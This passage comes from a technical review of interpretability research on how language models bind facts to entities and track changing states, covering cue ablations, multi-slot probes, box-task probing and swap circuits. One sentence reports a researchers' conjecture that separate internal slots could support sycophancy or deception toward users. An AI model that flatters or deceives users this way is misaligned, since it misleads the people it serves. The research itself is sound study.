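|---|---|---|---|
| All three cues | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional cue | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical cue | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive cue | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

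The full formula averages 0.95, which is the 95% agreement the paper reports. For Qwen2.5-7B and a sports task, the scores were between 0.92 and 0.95. Exact position alone, the standard explanation from short lists, did slightly worse on average than giving every group the same probability. The ablations also confirm that the lexical cue barely matters when the answer comes first in its group, and that the reflexive cue barely matters when the answer comes last.

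The 95% measures agreement between average distributions over the 20 candidates, not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. Giving every candidate equal probability would score about 0.5. The data come from interventions that made the cues conflict, and such conflicts are rare in ordinary text.

### Adding filler text

To test longer and more natural text, the researchers put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. In Gemma-2-2B, the mixture of cues changed little when the text became ten times longer. With more filler, the lexical cue weakened and the model relied slightly more on position. But at 10,000 tokens, there was almost no positional information for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

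This is a limited test of open-ended text because the researchers chose filler with nothing to bind. A novel or a legal contract would introduce other people and objects between the groups that would compete with the ones in the question.

### Several cues and no single address

A mixture of cues is more robust than a single index. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional cue agree with either the lexical or the reflexive cue, the model consistently gave the answer that both supported. When they removed the word that the lexical or reflexive cue pointed to, the model relied on position instead, but its answers were spread over neighbouring groups.

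But this also means that an entity has no single address in the model. The vector at the end of the question can hold "second group", "Ann" and a pointer to "pie" at once, and changing one leaves the others in place. None of the three is a lasting representation of Ann, since even the pointer leads only to a word in the prompt.

Even the positional cue can have more than one part. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts that state several relations for each entity, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the vectors for the cities formed a grid, with the order of the people along one direction and the order of the relations along the other. Moving a vector across the grid changed how strongly the model favoured that city as the answer. Their question format, "like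 Sean to Perm, Jose to?", does not name the relation, so the model may have had to rely on order more than usual.

### Models that rely less on position

In all nine models in the 2025 study, every layer uses rotary position encoding, which adds position information to attention. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, including nine hybrids that vary the encoding between layers or leave it out of some. The positional cue was the most common of the three in all 13 standard models, but the lexical or reflexive cue was the most common in every hybrid.

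Among answers that matched one of the three routes, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model, the two extremes. The closest models from the two groups were nearly equal, with about 37% in Llama-3.1-8B and 35% in the hybrid Command R7B.

These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three versions of a 665-million-parameter model that differed only in their attention design. Limiting half the layers to nearby tokens did not reduce the use of position. When the other layers also had no position encoding, positional answers fell from 17.6% to 10.0% and lexical answers rose from 56.6% to 68.6%. A probe's accuracy at reading an item's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%, while its accuracy at reading the item's paired object stayed at 99%.

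With texts of 16,000 tokens, the version with less position encoding found 81% of the values when a question asked for several at once, compared with 35% for the standard version. But it was worse at choosing one of four similar keys, scoring 57% compared with the standard version's 85% when the keys shared two of their four words. We would expect these results from a model that relies more on words, but the experiment did not directly test whether that reliance caused the change in scores.

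### Poor recall from the middle of long texts

Language models often recall information from the middle of a long text less well than information near the beginning or end. Researchers call this "lost in the middle". Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that it could result from a noisy positional cue combined with a lexical cue that weakens as the text gets longer, but their experiments measured which cue a model follows when cues conflict, not how often it gets ordinary questions wrong.

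The effect still occurs in some recent systems. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use a person's history, found that performance dipped for information in the middle of histories of around 400,000 tokens or more in every configuration it tested. However, *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such dip when Claude retrieved facts with unique identifiers, even with 97.5% of its context window in use. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) found that further training on long texts substantially reduced the problem in Hunyuan-A13B.

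Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested the positional explanation more directly, using lists that gave each entity a task. In all seven models they examined, an entity's place in the list helped predict whether the model would answer wrongly, and overlap between the entities' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. However, recall was best for early items and did not rise again at the end of the list. Wrong answers also came from neighbouring places in the list no more often than chance would predict, although a noisy positional cue should produce such errors. They put 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question, which may have removed the advantage of the last items.

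Competition between similar statements may matter more than a statement's position or the text's length. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time. With other statements about secret codes instead, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% for texts of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the loss came from statements that gave a different code for the river, which left the question without a clear right answer. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens with no such contradiction, all five models tested scored at least 97%. The code comes last in its statement, which should favour the lexical route, so other arrangements could be harder.

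Some errors also occur after the model has found the right item. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave lists of eight pairs to models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters and trained probes to read the answer from the vector at the last token. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still identified the correct item about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% by chance. In a related test with six pairs, steering eight models towards the probe's answer raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points, although it also made some correct answers wrong. A noisy positional cue cannot fully explain these errors, because the vector contained enough information to identify the right item.

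## Two entities represented on one token

In the retrieval mechanisms described so far, a model finds facts about an entity at the tokens that describe it. Given "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the model can answer a question about Alice by attending to her sentence. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found that in the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, the tokens in Bob's sentence also carry information about Alice, but the model uses this second copy of the information for only some kinds of question.

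### A probe with several classifiers

Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as patient, brave or calm, which four sentences imply without naming. For example, one character is bad at poker because his face gives everything away. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop of every sentence, in layer 45 of the model's 64, which gave 32 vectors per prompt.

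An ordinary probe gives one answer per vector, so it can't report two characters' traits from the same full stop. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a multi-slot probe. It has several linear classifiers, called slots, which all the characters share, and each slot reads a trait from the vector in its own way. It also has a router for each character, from the first in the list to the eighth, which calculates how much weight to give each slot. For a vector h, slot k produces a score for every trait, and the router for character e produces a weight for every slot:

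zₖ = Wₖᵀh

αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

The probe combines the scores using these weights and turns the totals into probabilities for that character's trait:

pₑ = softmax(Σₖ αₑₖ zₖ)

The probe learns the matrices Wₖ and Rₑ in training.

Suppose there are only two slots and two traits, and that Alice is patient and Bob is brave. At one of Bob's full stops, the vector produces scores of 0 for "patient" and 4 for "brave" in slot 1, and 4 and 0 in slot 2. If Alice's router weights the slots 0.1 and 0.9, her totals are 3.6 for "patient" and 0.4 for "brave", which makes "patient" 96% probable. If, for the same vector, Bob's router uses weights of 0.95 and 0.05, his totals are 0.2 and 3.8, which makes "brave" 97% probable.

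Bogdan and Lindsey trained the slots and routers together to predict, at every full stop, the trait of every character described so far. They did not specify what any slot should stand for. They held out a fifth of the prompts for testing.

### What Bob's tokens carry

The probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly at the full stops in sentences about that character. At the same full stops, it also identified the previous character's trait well. Accuracy fell steeply for earlier characters, except for the first in the list, whose trait the probe could still identify far into the text.

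With four slots, one specialised in whichever character the text was describing and another in the character before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The table gives overall accuracy, averaged over all the full stops and all the characters described so far:

| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots | 5 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% | 57.9% |
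| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.8% |

A one-slot probe must predict the same trait for every character at a given token. If it always predicted the current character's trait and matched the others only by chance, it would score about 27%. A two-slot probe that also always predicted the previous character's trait correctly would score about 46%. The measured scores for one and two slots are close to these values, so most of what the probe can read at a token concerns the current and previous characters.

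Bogdan and Lindsey also trained a separate classifier for every combination of full stop and character and found much the same pattern, so the result does not depend on the routers.

The weights for the current-entity and prior-entity slots have a correlation of only 0.11, so the direction for "this character is patient" is almost unrelated to the one for "the previous character is patient". Bogdan and Lindsey also measured how similar the weights for each pair of traits, such as "patient" and "calm", are within each slot. These similarities had a correlation of 0.34 between the two slots. If the prior-entity slot were a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, the similarities would match exactly and the correlation would be 1.

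These correlations describe the probe's weights, which may include directions the model never uses. Noise in the weights would also lower both correlations. Still, the two traits must be at least partly separate in the vector, because the probe can distinguish which trait belongs to which character.

Which slot holds a character's trait depends on how far the text has got, not on who the character is. When Carol's description begins, Bob's trait moves to the prior-entity slot and Alice's becomes hard to read. So Alice's trait is represented one way on her own tokens and another way on Bob's, rather than by a single representation that stays with her through the text.

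This could mislead researchers who label sparse autoencoder latents by looking at the text where each is most active. A latent that responds to "Bob is cool" because the previous character was tall would probably get the wrong label.

Both slots also appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Another slot represented characters that the same speaker had described earlier, but no slot was permanently assigned to the user or the assistant. When either of them described themselves, the model represented their traits much as it did anyone else's.

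Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that separate slots could let a model represent a user's opinion alongside other beliefs, which sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or deception might require. This is conjecture, since their experiments covered the traits of characters and did not test either behaviour.

### Four causal tests

Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether the model uses the copy by giving it short lists such as "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny.", followed by similar sentences about David and Elaine. They ran four tests with 200 trials each.

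One question was who came after Alice. The vectors in Alice's sentence can't contain the answer, because Bob has not yet appeared, but those in Bob's sentence can record that Alice came before him. The researchers made a second list in which Alice and Carol changed places, so David came after Alice. They then copied the activations for Bob's and David's sentences from the second list into the run on the first. Both sentences had the same words and positions in the two lists, so only the information about earlier text differed. Copying the activations raised the logit for "David" relative to "Bob".

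Copying only the key vectors, which determine where attention goes, had a larger effect than copying only the value vectors, which supply the information that attention moves. The model therefore seems to find Bob partly by attending to tokens that encode "the previous character is Alice". Bogdan and Lindsey call this entity-level induction, by analogy with induction heads, which match repeated tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes an intermediate case, concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word instead of its separate tokens. Entity-level induction has to link one character to the next even though other words separate their names.

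The model also used information about the previous character when asked whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. Copying activations would be a poor test here, because Bob's vectors in a list with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. Bogdan and Lindsey used steering instead. From 1,000 lists, they averaged the vectors at trait words that followed a character with trait x, which gave a vector v(x) for "the previous character is x". In a list without conflicts, they added this change at "cool":

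Δ = 0.1 × (v(uncool) − v(tall))

The change weakens the information that Alice is tall and adds a trait opposite to Bob's. Adding this change to the input of the MLP layers made the model more likely to report a conflict, and adding its reverse made this less likely. Steering the keys and values at the same word did not make the model report a conflict. MLP neurons at the word for Bob's trait seem to combine that trait with the previous character's.

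They chose the factor of 0.1 after stronger steering disrupted the model's answers, which sometimes gave Bob's trait as unknown. They applied the change at every layer, so even a tenth of the vector is a substantial intervention. When they steered Alice's own trait word, both directions made "yes" more likely, which looks like general damage to the model. Such damage is a harder explanation to apply to Bob's trait word, where the two directions had opposite effects.

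The other two tests gave a different result. In one, the question was whether the list contained anyone tall. Alice was tall in the first list and funny in the second. Copying the activations for her sentence from the first list into the second made the model more likely to answer "yes", but copying those for Bob's sentence had almost no effect.

In the last test, the model had to complete "The tall character is named". Alice and Carol swapped traits between the two lists. Copying the activations for Alice's and Carol's sentences moved the answer towards the other name, but copying those for Bob's and David's did not. Bogdan and Lindsey also report that steering with prior-entity directions had no effect when they asked the model to recite a whole list.

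### Information that is present but not used

The last two tests indicate that the model doesn't use Bob's tokens to answer questions about Alice, even though a probe can read her trait from them. On their own, these results could mean only that the intervention was too weak or that short lists don't produce a copy. But in the other two tests, changes at the tokens just after Alice's sentence did alter the answers. Of those two, the conflict test is the more relevant comparison because it also concerns traits, while the question of who came after Alice requires only her name.

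The copy is probably of little use when a question concerns Alice alone, because the model can attend directly to her sentence. Comparing neighbours requires information about both in one place, which is first possible in Bob's sentence. The tests don't show whether the model would use the copy if Alice's own tokens were missing. In the test for a tall character, her tokens were still there and still described her as funny.

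A model can also use information that probes barely recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the tokens for the objects changed the answer, even though probes recovered little information about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from those tokens, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

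Unused information sometimes accompanies a mistake. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models texts that assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler after each, then asked for KEY1. They compare how much information about the correct answer V is in the model's internal state H with how much is in its choice Y:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

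The term I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. If H identifies the answer but Y is unrelated to it, η is 0.

When Qwen2.5-3B chose the wrong word after 256 tokens of filler, a probe recovered the right one 74% of the time. A probe that only detected the two candidate words in the text and guessed between them would score about 50%, far above the 2% chance level that Karim and colleagues use, which assumes about 50 candidate words. Their clearer evidence is that, with 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment near the question raised correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

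In that case, the model answered wrongly even though its final vector contained relevant information. The model can leave the copy of Alice's trait at Bob's tokens unused without making an error, because it gets the trait from Alice's own sentence.

### Two facts that share an object

Bogdan and Lindsey next used pairs of sentences in which a model could not rely on separate tokens for separate facts, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

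Linguists call this construction right-node raising. *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar* treats "NAFTA" as the object of both verbs in a similar sentence, "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA". Likewise, "food" is what Alice prepares and what Bob consumes. Neither fact is complete until "food" appears, so it is useful for the model to represent both at that word.

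The researchers wrote 100 pairs of sentences and asked four questions about each. They began the answer for the model, as in "Alice is the one who prepares", so that the next word should be "food" or "drinks". Two control conditions gave the same facts in forms that let the model store them at different tokens:

| Condition | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared object | Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. | Most models made frequent errors |
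| Separated | Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food. | Most models were nearly perfect |
| Flipped | Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob. | Models did substantially better than with a shared object |

In the flipped condition, the object comes first, so the model can store one fact at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

Random guessing between the two objects would score 50%, but even a score of 75% does not show that a model can do the task. A model could represent only one fact per object, linking "food" to "Alice prepares" and "drinks" to "Bob prepares". It would answer both questions about preparing correctly and guess on the two about consuming, so its expected score would be (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4, or 75%.

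Qwen3-32B, the smallest model in this test, scored barely above chance. Larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Within each family, the more capable models always did better. The scores exclude responses that named neither object, which made up at most 21% of any model's responses.

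The controls show that most of the models can keep track of the same facts when they are worded differently. The controls do not fully isolate the problem of putting two facts on one token, because right-node raising is probably less common in ordinary text than either control form, and the models may have been trained on fewer examples of it. Bogdan and Lindsey measured only the answers in this experiment, not the activations at "food". They describe the question as trivial for a human but did not test people.

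Nor do the answers show how Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro solve the task, and the mechanism in these closed models remains unknown. Bogdan and Lindsey propose three possibilities:

- The model might compress each subject and verb into a single vector, such as one for "Alice prepares", and store both vectors at "food". The binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found could in principle support this.
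- It might use slots, with "Alice" and "prepares" in one and "Bob" and "consumes" in another.
- It might avoid putting two facts on one token by storing one at "food" and the other at the full stop.

All of these tests required an immediate answer. A model that writes out its reasoning first can restate the sentence as "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most of the models handled this form almost perfectly.

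## What happens when the described world changes

In the binding experiments, each fact in the text stayed true throughout. But most stories contain changes, and the last of the five tests of a stable entity representation is whether a model updates it correctly. If Alice moves from Paris to Rome, the model has to replace her link to Paris with one to Rome and keep the other links.

### The box task

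The most influential test comes from Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one, or move one to another box. The model has to name the contents of one box at the end. This shortened example has three boxes:

| Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
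| Initial description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| Put the watch into Box 1. | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| Remove the jar from Box 2. | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1. | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

If the text continues "Box 1 contains", the model should name the peach, the watch and the apple, in any order.

Each operation changes at most two boxes, so a model can often answer correctly by repeating the initial description. Kim and Schuster therefore separately scored the boxes whose contents had changed. For these boxes, GPT-3 and two Flan-T5 models mostly gave the original contents. GPT-3.5 did better, naming exactly the right objects more than 25% of the time even after seven operations on the same box.

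The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of code as well as ordinary text. Kim and Schuster suggest that this helped because understanding a program requires tracking the values of its variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) reached the same conclusion with DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 models. Code is not essential, though. After fine-tuning on the box task, T5, a much smaller model trained mainly on text, was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. Without pretraining, the same network almost always answered that the box was empty.

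The box task may also understate how well models track entities. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that models track entities far better in natural stories, and suggests that the procedural demands of the box task account for some of the earlier failures.

### Keeping a running picture or assembling the answer

A model could keep track of all the boxes and update their states after every sentence, so that answering the question requires only a lookup. Alternatively, it could wait until the question names a box, then gather what the text says about that box and work out the answer. The sentences come before the question, so their vectors can't contain information about which box it will name. A model using the first method therefore has to track every box, while one using the second has to work out the state of only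 one.

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues tested these alternatives mainly in CodeLlama-13B, and also in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. They trained linear probes on the vector at the last token of "Box 1 contains the". One set of probes predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, held each object, and another predicted only whether each object was in the box named in the question.

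In CodeLlama-13B, the probes for the whole world stayed below 0.3 at every layer, where chance is about 0.12, while the probes for the queried box reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. These scores cover only objects the text mentions, since a probe can easily be right about the many objects that never appear. Other probes could identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the last vector holds information about the other boxes' objects, but that information is not sorted by box. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

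A continuously updated representation of the boxes' contents could still exist at other tokens. Tang and colleagues looked for one at the box number in each operation, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1". Probes there were poor at identifying the current contents of that box. In CodeLlama-13B, only 13% of the objects they classified as present were actually there, compared with 57% at the end of the question. However, this test is weaker evidence than the one at the end of the question because it used only the last layer, where vectors may mostly serve to predict the next word.

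After it reads the question, the model seems to combine the operations in parallel rather than work through them in order, one layer after another. If it worked in order and a box's contents changed twice, the original contents should be easiest to read in early layers, the intermediate contents in later ones, and the final contents in the last of these layers. Tang and colleagues found that probes for the earlier states were less accurate than those for the final state and did not peak in earlier layers.

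These models were not very good at the task in the format that the probes used. CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents of a changed box at most 23% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the number of changes. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% after a single change. Tang and colleagues found signs that worked examples can alter the mechanism, so the same model might track boxes differently when it does well. The comparison across layers is less open to this objection because it included only texts for which the model had answered correctly.

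### How models put and remove objects

Models treat an object that the text puts into a box much like one that was there from the start. In the circuit for unchanging lists, attention heads pass on an object's place in the order of mention, and later heads use that position to find and copy the object. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B uses many of the same late heads for objects added by "put". The heads that first link an object to its box are mostly different, but the model still did well when the researchers swapped the two sets. The directions that carry the object's position are also much the same in both cases.

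Removal is harder to study because the correct result is for the model not to name the removed object. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 0". Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text but raised the apple's less, so the apple fell in the ranking. This also happened, more weakly, when the question was about another box. The same general suppression appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, neither of which was specially trained on code.

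Tang and colleagues propose that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object, which later makes the model less likely to name that object. To find the tag, they trained probes to tell whether an object was absent from a box, present in it or removed from it. In the early layers, the probes could read this information at the object and box number tokens ("jar" and "2" in "Remove the jar from Box 2").

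They then erased the directions that the probes relied on, at one token and one layer at a time. If the model uses the tag at that token, erasing it should make the model name the jar again when asked about Box 2, while still naming the clock. Erasing the tag at "jar" had this effect in the early layers, but erasing it at "2" did not bring the jar back. The model could use the information at "2" to identify which box the jar had left, but it relies on the information at "jar", which seems to record only that the jar is gone.

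Moving an object combines the two operations. In "Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1", the word "apple" gets a remove tag, and the new box's number, "1", carries a signal that the apple is now there. That signal presumably has to outweigh the tag, or the model would never name a moved object in its new box.

### Failures that the remove tag predicts

In the original box task, every object is in at most one place, so suppressing the jar everywhere gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which it would not, with 300 examples of each:

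- **Removal from the wrong box.** The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 should still contain the hat.
- **Duplicate objects.** There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and the text removes the one in Box 0. Box 3 should still contain a pill.
- **Reintroduced objects.** The text removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it into Box 0. Box 0 should contain the peach.

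This table gives the share of texts in which the model wrongly left the object out. It also gives the share of those failures that the researchers repaired by erasing the remove tag at the object's name:

| | CodeLlama-13B, failures | Llama-3.1-70B, failures | CodeLlama-13B, repaired | Llama-3.1-70B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Duplicate objects | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
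| Reintroduced objects | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The repairs are important evidence because CodeLlama-13B often leaves objects out for other reasons. When a box held both original and added objects, the model usually named one group and omitted the other. If this tendency explained all the omissions, erasing the tag should not restore the missing object so often. The repair rates may be slight overestimates because each comes from the best layer, and the 0.50 for Llama-3.1-70B is based on only about three failures.

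The wrong-box test is also debatable as a measure of error. An instruction to remove the hat from a box that doesn't contain it looks like a mistake, so a cooperative reader might remove the hat from wherever it is. The duplicate test doesn't have this ambiguity, and both models failed it less often.

The most informative result may be that Llama-3.1-70B almost never failed with reintroduced objects. If the model used a tag that suppressed the peach everywhere, regardless of what followed, it would often fail in these cases. Its results fit a slightly better rule, which is to rely on the last sentence that names the object. This rule correctly places the peach in Box 0, but it fails when the last sentence about the hat names the wrong box, or when the last sentence about a pill concerns a different pill. Tang and colleagues did not test this rule directly.

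The rule also shows a limitation of the ordinary box task. Because each operation names its object, the last mention of an object always gives its location or shows that it is gone. A model can therefore solve the task without updating a representation of the boxes, and this method is not necessarily worse.

### Swapping two boxes

A swap avoids this weakness because it can change where objects are without naming them. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg used short texts about three boxes. In one text, Box R holds a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. When asked what Box R contains, the model should answer "sock", although this is not stated in the text.

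Suppose that the boxes and their objects start with the binding IDs 0, 1 and 2. A model with a running picture would change the links as soon as it read the swap. Oh and Demberg propose instead that the original links stay in place and that the model changes only the ID it looks up when it answers. For this swap, the change is

ρ(0) = 1, ρ(1) = 0, ρ(2) = 2

A question about Box R starts with ID 0. The model changes this ID to 1 and retrieves the sock, the object that still has ID 1.

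They tested this with activation patching in Gemma2-9B. Information about the two boxes reached the answer through the swap sentence and the question. Information about the sock went directly from the original word "sock" to the end of the prompt, without passing through an updated representation of Box R. They also copied vectors from a run with different bindings, either at the full stop after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. Copying at the full stop affected only questions about one box, while copying at the colon had a stronger effect and worked for questions about all three. If the model had built the complete new arrangement at the full stop, copying the vector there should have changed all three answers.

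A small set of attention heads accounts for most of the models' accuracy on this task. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads, on their own, chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of the same size. Guessing among the three objects would be right about 33% of the time. Circuits in Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B also kept most of the full model's accuracy.

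One group of heads selects which earlier object to retrieve by its position in the text rather than by the word itself. When Oh and Demberg copied this group's attention pattern from a text in which the answer belonged to the first pair, the logit for "rabbit", the first object in the original text, rose by 6.79. When the other text contained different objects in the same arrangement, copying the attention pattern raised the logit for that text's answer by only 0.26.

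Oh and Demberg also shifted the binding IDs in these heads' queries and keys. In Gemma2-9B, shifting either one alone sent attention to the wrong object, but shifting both largely cancelled the effect. The Llama models, whose binding signal is mainly in the keys, did not show this cancellation.

Tang and colleagues suggest that models don't update step by step because the operations name the objects, so the answer is already in the text. The swap experiments show that models may delay the update even when the operation doesn't name the objects. But one swap requires only one change of ID, which a model can easily make at the end. The main experiments used three boxes, and a further test with more boxes and an irrelevant second swap gave similar results. Neither the main experiments nor the further test shows what happens when many swaps affect the same box.

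### Evidence for maintained states

Earlier work had suggested that models update their representation of the described world as it changes. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied T5 and BART after fine-tuning them on two kinds of text. Each Alchemy text describes seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld is a text adventure in which a player opens doors and picks up objects.

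The researchers trained linear probes to predict a beaker's final contents from the vectors for the words that first described it. In both models, an encoder processes the whole text before the model writes anything, and each of its vectors can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The vector for "the first beaker" can therefore include the effect of a later instruction to drain it. In Llama and Gemma, later text cannot change the vectors at an earlier mention.

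The probes got about 75% of the beakers right in both models, but they recovered the state of all the beakers together only 14% of the time in T5 and 8% in BART. In TextWorld, they got 95 to 97% of entities and pairs of entities right. Information about a beaker was mostly confined to the words that described it, which resembles one updated record per object.

Kim and Schuster reanalysed the Alchemy results and found little evidence of real tracking. A beaker's contents were the same as at the start in 62.7% of cases. In many others the beaker ended up empty, which a model can infer from an instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in it. Together, these easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe scored 86.8% on them and only 3.1% on the rest, where the answer depended on combining the initial contents with later changes.

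Li, Nye and Andreas also intervened on the model's vectors. They took one text that drained the first beaker and another that drained the second, and copied the vectors for the second beaker from the second text into the first. The model should then treat both beakers as empty and not suggest pouring from either. T5's next instruction was consistent with this 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts, so the model uses the information in these vectors. But because draining was the only change, the experiment shows only that a vector can record that a beaker is empty. It doesn't show that the model can work out the result of several changes.

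Language models trained on board games provide clearer evidence. Kim and Schuster describe a GPT model trained on Othello moves, whose predictions of legal moves are linked to its internal representation of the board. They also mention work in which GPT-2 learned to predict valid chess moves from a compact list of earlier moves, but correct moves alone do not show how the model produces them.

In Othello, a player places a disc on a square and turns over the opposing discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs. The list of moves records the square but not which discs changed colour. A disc can change colour many times without its square being mentioned again, so a rule based on the square's last mention would fail. Legal moves also depend on discs all over the board, so representing the whole board would help a model predict a legal move at each turn.

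### Tracking permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied a simple version of the problem, in which a model tracks the order of a few objects as they are rearranged. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained and some from scratch, on sequences of 100 rearrangements, or permutations, of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to output the current order.

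Li, Guo and Andreas considered whether a model might apply the permutations one at a time, with each layer adding the next step, but they found no evidence of this. Some models seemed to combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. They call this the associative algorithm.

Suppose the objects start in the order ABC, and the instructions are to swap the first two, swap the last two, swap the first two, and swap the last two. Step by step, the order becomes BAC, BCA, CBA and finally CAB. The associative algorithm first combines the instructions in pairs. Swapping the first two objects and then the last two moves the first object to the end, whatever the objects are. The third and fourth instructions together do the same. Moving the first object to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, which is the same result, but the model can work out both pairs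 at once.

After layer l, the vector at each position represents the combined effect of the last 2ˡ permutations, or of all of them if there are fewer. The idealised algorithm therefore needs three layers for eight permutations and seven layers for 100. Patching results fitted this pattern, since at deeper layers the researchers had to restore exponentially longer stretches from the start of the sequence to change the final answer. Probes at deeper layers also recovered the correct order for exponentially longer sequences.

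Other models added a shortcut based on parity, which is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Three objects have six possible orders, and an even number of swaps leaves only ABC, BCA and CAB. These models computed the parity in early layers and then used something like the associative algorithm to choose among the remaining orders. They generally did worse on longer sequences. Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned.

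These models represent the state after every step, but they don't compute it by revising the previous state. In much of the network, a vector represents a change, such as "move the first object to the end", rather than an arrangement of the objects. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary text.

### Why task and training may matter

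These results come from models trained on very different tasks. The permutation models had to give the complete state after every step, and the Othello model had to predict moves that depended on the whole board. A model that reads about boxes usually has to predict only the next sentence, such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and tracking the contents of every box would improve that prediction very little. Ordinary training therefore does little to encourage a representation of all seven boxes before a question comes.

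*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) found that giving a language model the true state of the beakers in Alchemy during training, but not afterwards, significantly improved its predictions of both the state and the text.

The wording of an operation also affects how hard it is to track. When an operation names its object, a model can copy the answer from an earlier sentence. "Move the contents of Box H to Box F" doesn't name the object, so the model has to track what was in Box H, which may depend on other such moves. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) used a version of the box task with only this kind of move and found that longer chains of moves are harder for standard transformers. In Kim and Schuster's version, which included some of these moves, GPT-3.5's accuracy quickly fell towards the guessing baseline as the number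 of operations grew.

T5 and BART also differ from the other models in that their encoders can store a later change at the first mention of an object. The studies differ in architecture, training and text, so we can't tell from them which matters most. A useful comparison would be to train one model to report all the boxes after every sentence and another to answer only at the end, then apply the same probes to both.

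### Limits set by depth

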